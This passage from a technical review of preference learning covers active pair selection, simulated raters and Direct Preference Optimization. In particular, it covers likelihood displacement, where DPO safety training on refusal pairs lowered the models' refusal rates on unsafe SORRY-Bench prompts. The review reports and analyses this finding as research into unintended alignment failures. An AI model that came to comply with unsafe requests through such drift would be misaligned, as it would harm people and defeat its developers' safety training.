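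The test used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and an AI rater. After 1,400 comparisons, the best of five mixtures predicted 59.7% of test preferences correctly, against 56.1% for random pairs, averaged over three runs. After 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, but from a single run. All five mixtures beat random pairs both times, but the best mixture's measured lead is probably too large because the researchers picked that mixture by its test result.

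### Comparisons with random choice

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) independently tested several selection rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Thirty open-weight language models wrote responses to each prompt, an ensemble reward model helped choose two of them, and a language model judged which was better. They then used the finished datasets to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table gives the gains over the untrained starting point, on a scale from 0 to 1.

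| How the pairs were chosen | Language model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues explain that double Thompson sampling often compares two strong answers, which gives DPO a weak training signal. Their own methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, instead look for pairs in which one response is probably much better than the other. The team treats differences below 0.008 for language models and 0.02 for reward models as insignificant. By this standard, infomax did worse than random choice for DPO and about as well for reward modelling.

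This doesn't directly contradict the Gemma result. Asghari and colleagues use the labels to train a reward model and then train the language model on pairs with a large gap in score, so the labelled pairs needn't have large gaps. The two versions of infomax also differ. Melikidze and colleagues calculate a separate margin of error for each response and combine the margins, which ignores any correlation between the scores.

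Suppose the scores of A and B each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.8. The standard deviation of their difference is then 0.63. With margins of one standard deviation, the separate calculation gives their difference a margin of 2. It therefore overstates the uncertainty when comparing similar responses, which may have reduced infomax's advantage.

Other 2026 work also disagrees about which pairs to label. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties because their outcomes are the most ambiguous. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active selection for online DPO with random selection at equal budgets and, as its title indicates, finds random selection a strong competitor. *ActiveDPO* (2025) argues that different language models need different preference data, so labels chosen for one model could be less useful for its successor.

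### Simulated raters

The simulated rater in the Gemma experiment follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly and uses one score per response, so its underlying preferences can't contain cycles. It also can't represent groups of people with different tastes, except as random noise. The reward model being trained makes the same assumptions, which real raters would often break.

The same simulator supplied the labels and judged the results, so the measured saving is in learning this simulator's preferences, including any that differ from people's. Asghari and colleagues argue that a rater based on a much larger model behaves in more complex ways than the model being trained, as people would. That complexity makes the task harder but doesn't test the Bradley-Terry assumption. A trial with human raters, judged by other people, would be much stronger evidence.

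### Shared blind spots

If two responses have the same embedding, every member gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The variance is zero, as with identical listed features in the section on dueling bandits, so the algorithm will choose almost any other pair first. A hundred members are no better than ten, because they all depend on the same backbone.

The backbone learns from the labels, so it could start to separate the two responses if raters compare other pairs that differ in the same way. Online RLHF would sometimes show raters such a pair by chance. A developer could keep this protection by choosing a small share of the pairs at random.

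*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty and finds that none was always best. Small heads on a fixed language model did worse than methods that also trained the language model, unless that model had already been trained to predict preferences. One of the better methods for general-purpose language models gives each ensemble member its own small adjustments throughout the model, so that members can learn different features. This method takes more computation, and *RewardUQ* tested it only on models of up to 4 billion parameters.

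*RewardUQ* also checks whether the stated probabilities match how often responses win. This check can reveal overconfidence on average, but a reward model could pass it and still be confidently wrong about something that rarely matters in the test data.

### Features that drift during training

In the Gemma experiment, the backbone changes after every batch, which changes the input to the prior networks. Their scores for the same text therefore change, even though their weights stay fixed. In the earlier example, two prior networks gave A leads of +2 and −2, and the trainable networks corrected both to 1. If a change in the backbone moves the prior outputs to +2.5 and −2.5, the same corrections give 1.5 and 0.5. The members now disagree about a comparison they had agreed on after training on labels, so the algorithm may request another label for it.

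Drift can also make members agree about a comparison that no label has informed. As described, each update uses only the latest 64 choices, so earlier labels don't automatically correct either error. Asghari and colleagues don't report the size of this effect. They could measure it by tracking the members' disagreement on pairs that raters labelled much earlier.

The two 2024 methods avoid this kind of drift by keeping the backbone fixed, but then the embedding can't learn from the labels. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains the whole reward network but calculates uncertainty from its gradients at the start of training. A label then lowers the uncertainty of every pair whose difference in initial gradients is similar to that of the labelled pair. This measure of similarity stays fixed, but it leaves out features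 that the network learns later.

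## Preference training that changes responses nobody rated

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in the section on rankings, trains the language model directly on each label, which also changes the probabilities of responses that nobody rated. Unlike the method in the previous section, DPO has no ensemble to measure how uncertain those changes are.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied a side effect that they call likelihood displacement. Training on a preferred and a rejected response can make both less likely, which makes other responses more likely. Sometimes those responses mean the opposite of what the rater preferred.

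### How DPO works

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives DPO from the exact solution to the first section's RLHF objective, the average reward minus β times the distance from the starting model. For a reward r, the best possible model gives response y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π₀(y) is the response's probability under the starting model and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

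r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from another. This leaves β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), the score s(y) from the section on rankings, which contains only the language model's own probabilities. The loss is −log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected)).

The developer can therefore skip the reward model and reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced this method but left open how well it generalises beyond the training data compared with an explicit reward model.

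The loss falls whenever the preferred response's probability rises relative to the rejected one's, even if both probabilities fall. The table shows an invented example with β = 0.1.

| | Preferred | Rejected | All other responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.693 |
| Preferred response rises | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.616 |
| Both responses fall | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.616 |

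In both of the last two rows, the preferred response is ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss is the same. GraphDPO, from the section on rankings, has the same weakness because its loss also depends only on differences between scores.

### "No", "Never" and "Yes"

Razin and colleagues looked for displacement in the simplest setting they could find. Each prompt asked the model whether it would say a statement such as "Doing bad things is sometimes necessary in order to accomplish important goals", an example Razin gives in a 2025 talk. The model answered with a single token, such as "Yes", "No" or "Never".

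The team first fine-tuned each model on suitable answers, then ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt with one pair of answers. They did this ten times with different prompts and dropped any run where the loss rose at any step. In the table, "other spellings" means the same word with different capitalisation or a leading space, which the model treats as a separate token.

| Model | Training pair | Largest fall in the preferred answer | Largest gain after 5 steps | Largest gain after 100 steps |
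|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", +0.40 | Other spellings of "No", +0.84 |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "No", +0.82 | "No", +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "Yes", +0.53 | Other spellings of "Yes", +0.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Sure", +0.79 | "Sure", +0.86 |

The third column gives the largest fall between any two steps, not the change from start to finish. In the second and fourth rows, the preferred answer was much more likely at the end than at the start.

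Meaning reversed most clearly in the OLMo-1B runs, where "Yes" was among the three biggest gainers after five steps in all eight stable runs. The reversal didn't last, and by step 25 other spellings of "No" had gained 0.99. The experiment is good evidence that displacement happens easily, but weaker evidence that it leaves a model giving the opposite answer.

*LeanPO* (2025), a paper on video models, lists three earlier explanations for displacement: limited model capacity, conflicting signals from different tokens and examples, and a poor start from earlier fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues found displacement with one prompt and one-token answers, and also in models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning, so neither conflicting signals nor a poor start from fine-tuning is a necessary cause.

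### Why a third answer can gain

A language model has a vector W(z) for each token z. It gives the token a score, called a logit, of W(z) · h, where h is the hidden state for the prompt, and then turns the logits into probabilities. DPO moves h in the direction W(preferred) − W(rejected), so the logit of any token z changes in proportion to

W(z) · (W(preferred) − W(rejected)).

This has the same form as the first section's formula for the score of an unrated response. But probabilities must add up to 1, so a token whose logit rises less than average becomes less likely.

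For example, a vector of two numbers could represent how negative each answer is and how ordinary it is as a short reply. "Never" is more negative and less ordinary than "No".

| Answer | Vector | Change in logit, per unit of step size | Probability before | Probability after a step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | (2, 1) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| "Never" (rejected) | (3, −1) | −5 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
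| "Yes" | (−2, 1) | +4 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 2), so the update favours answers that are less negative and more ordinary. "Yes" fits that description better than "No" does. The negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share cancels in the subtraction, so it doesn't count in favour of "No".

Real vectors show a similar pattern. Razin and colleagues split the difference vector into a part along the preferred token's vector and a part at right angles to it. The second part was longer in all six cases they measured. For Gemma-2B with "No" and "Never", the first part had length 0.16 and the second 3.14, so the update was almost at right angles to the vector for "No".

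The example leaves out changes to the token vectors, which always push the preferred token's probability up. If training changed only those vectors and left h fixed, displacement could not occur with a single prompt and one-token answers.

### A score that predicts displacement

For longer responses, the hidden states at each position also matter. Let H(y) be the sum of the model's hidden states over all the positions in response y. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

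CHES = H(preferred) · H(rejected) − H(preferred) · H(preferred).

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the probability of the preferred response. The score is the first section's expression h(z) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected)) with the preferred response as z and the sign reversed.

The derivation treats every hidden state as a parameter that training can change freely. It also assumes that a set of coefficients all equal 1, although they can lie anywhere between −2 and 2. About 69% of these coefficients were positive on average in the models tested, so the score is a rough approximation.

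The CHES score nevertheless predicted displacement well. The team ranked preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, by CHES score and trained models separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Preferred responses became more probable in low-scoring groups and less probable in high-scoring ones, with larger drops at higher scores. Two simpler measures did not predict displacement: the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, and the similarity of their last hidden states.

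CHES also depends on response length. If H(preferred) is (2, 1) and the rejected response has the same average hidden state but is twice as long, H(rejected) is (4, 2) and the score is 10 − 5 = 5. At equal length, the score would be 0. Razin and colleagues noticed that high-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, but they didn't test how well length alone predicts displacement. For the safety experiment, they averaged the hidden states instead of summing them to remove this bias.

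### Training to refuse, with fewer refusals

The safety experiment used two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. The team took 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench test set and used 85% of them for training. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. The team always ranked a refusal above a non-refusal and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same type.

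One pass of DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. The only goal of training was to make the models refuse, so the drop was not the tradeoff developers often accept for a more helpful model.

For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. A preference label on such a pair means only that one refusal is better than the other, but DPO lowers the probability of the rejected refusal, and this can make refusals in general less likely. Training only on pairs of refusals reduced refusal rates. Training only on pairs of non-refusals also reduced them, which is less surprising because those pairs contain no refusal to learn from.

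Razin and colleagues fixed this by training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. They compared this method with two alternatives. One added a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term to the loss to directly reward a high probability for the preferred response. The other trained on refusals and non-refusals written by several models and labelled by human raters.

| Training | Change in log probability of preferred responses, Gemma | The same, Llama | Refusal rates |
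|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| All pairs, with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| 5% of pairs with lowest CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, by more than with the SFT term |
| Human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering improved refusal rates but did not stop displacement, as the preferred responses still became much less likely. The probability they lost seems to have gone mostly to other refusals. A model can word a refusal in many ways, so refusals can become more common overall even as one particular refusal becomes rare.

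The filter also discarded all but about 18 of some 370 training pairs. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. With one pass and batches of 32, 18 pairs would allow a single update, compared with about twelve for the full dataset. Fewer updates could explain a smaller drop in refusals, but not a rise. Training on a random 5% of the pairs would show how much the smaller dataset matters. It would also be useful to compare against keeping every pair with one refusal and one non-refusal, which requires only the judge's labels.

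### Learning dynamics and the squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a more general account of how training on one example changes a model's other predictions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies their account to models that refuse harmless requests, states the formula for a single token. After a small training step of size η, to a close approximation,

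change in log probabilities = −η × A × K × G.

- G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits of the training example.
- K measures how strongly a change in those logits carries over to the logits for another prompt. It consists of inner products between gradients, like the overlap in the previous section.
- A subtracts the average change, weighted by probability, so that the probabilities still add up to 1.

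In the example with "No" and "Never", K and G produce logit changes of 0, −5 and +4. A subtracts their weighted average, 0.7, from each change, so "No" becomes less likely even though its logit stays the same.

Ren and Sutherland hypothesize that this kind of spreading could also explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases from the response it was trained on for another.

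They also identify a "squeezing effect", which explains why running DPO for too long on responses from another source can make even the desired responses less likely. When training lowers the probability of one token, it raises the logit of each other token in proportion to its own current probability. The table shows an original calculation for one step of size 1.

| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
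|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.80 |
| Second | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.14 |
| Third | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.06 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

The rejected token's probability could fall by only 0.01, but the most likely token's probability rose by 0.10, nearly all of it from tokens that training was not meant to lower. If the preferred and rejected tokens follow exactly the same text, the upward push on the preferred token cancels this effect. After two responses diverge, their later tokens follow different text, so the upward push no longer cancels it.

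*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, finds that squeezing occurs when the rejected response is an "easy negative", one to which the model already assigns a low probability. Filtering out similar pairs could therefore reduce one cause of displacement but increase another, by leaving a dataset full of easy negatives. The risk was probably small in the safety experiment, because each model generated its own rejected responses, so their probabilities were not very low. Developers who use responses from other models would need to check for both problems.

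### Evidence and repairs since 2025

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measured the spread more directly, by tracking the probabilities of responses outside the training pair. Responses similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. When the model trained on many pairs, updates from one pair affected related responses in others. The paper calls this "semantic spillover" and suggests it may cause displacement. The spread can therefore help or harm, depending on which responses the model represents as similar.

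Researchers disagree about what to do with pairs of similar responses. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs, including those that cause displacement. Its method, MixDPO, keeps them and accounts for difficulty during training. On UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B, it did better than two methods that add a term to the DPO loss to protect the preferred response. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps these pairs, but it uses them only as comparisons that give information about an underlying goal and leaves them out of the DPO loss.

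Another approach changes the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let t be a response's new probability divided by its old one. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) considers penalties built from a function f(t) and proves that the lowest point of f must be at t = 1 or above to prevent displacement, though this may not be sufficient. DPO fails this condition because its standard penalty uses f(t) = t log t, which is lowest at about t = 0.37. The paper's alternative, SquaredPO, meets it. In tests, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks, but the main experiments used only one model and one dataset.

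*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to a missing normalizing constant, Z. Z depends on every possible response, but it cancels out of the DPO loss, so training doesn't account for responses outside the data. The paper adds a term to the loss to correct this and finds that the term acts mainly on tokens with very low probability.

Displacement may not be limited to DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the learning-dynamics analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trains on the model's own latest responses. It defines a score for each token that can identify harmful tokens before an update.

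### Overlap that nobody chose

In DPO, the overlap between responses consists of inner products inside the network, which come largely from earlier training on text. Two refusals get similar hidden states because they use similar language. An update against one refusal can therefore make a harmful answer more likely, even though disliking that refusal is no evidence that the rater would prefer a harmful answer.

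The training loss falls whether or not displacement occurs, so it can't be used to detect it. The probability of the preferred responses isn't a reliable indicator either, since it fell sharply in the filtered runs that increased refusals. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often makes models better at following instructions, so much of the displacement in practice is probably harmless.

CHES shows part of the overlap before training and requires running the model once over the dataset. But it predicts only how much probability the preferred response will lose, not which responses will gain probability. The theory gives a formula for the change in any particular response's probability, but a developer has to know which responses to check. In safety training, a developer could write a set of harmful answers in advance and track their probabilities during training, along with how often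 the model refuses new prompts.
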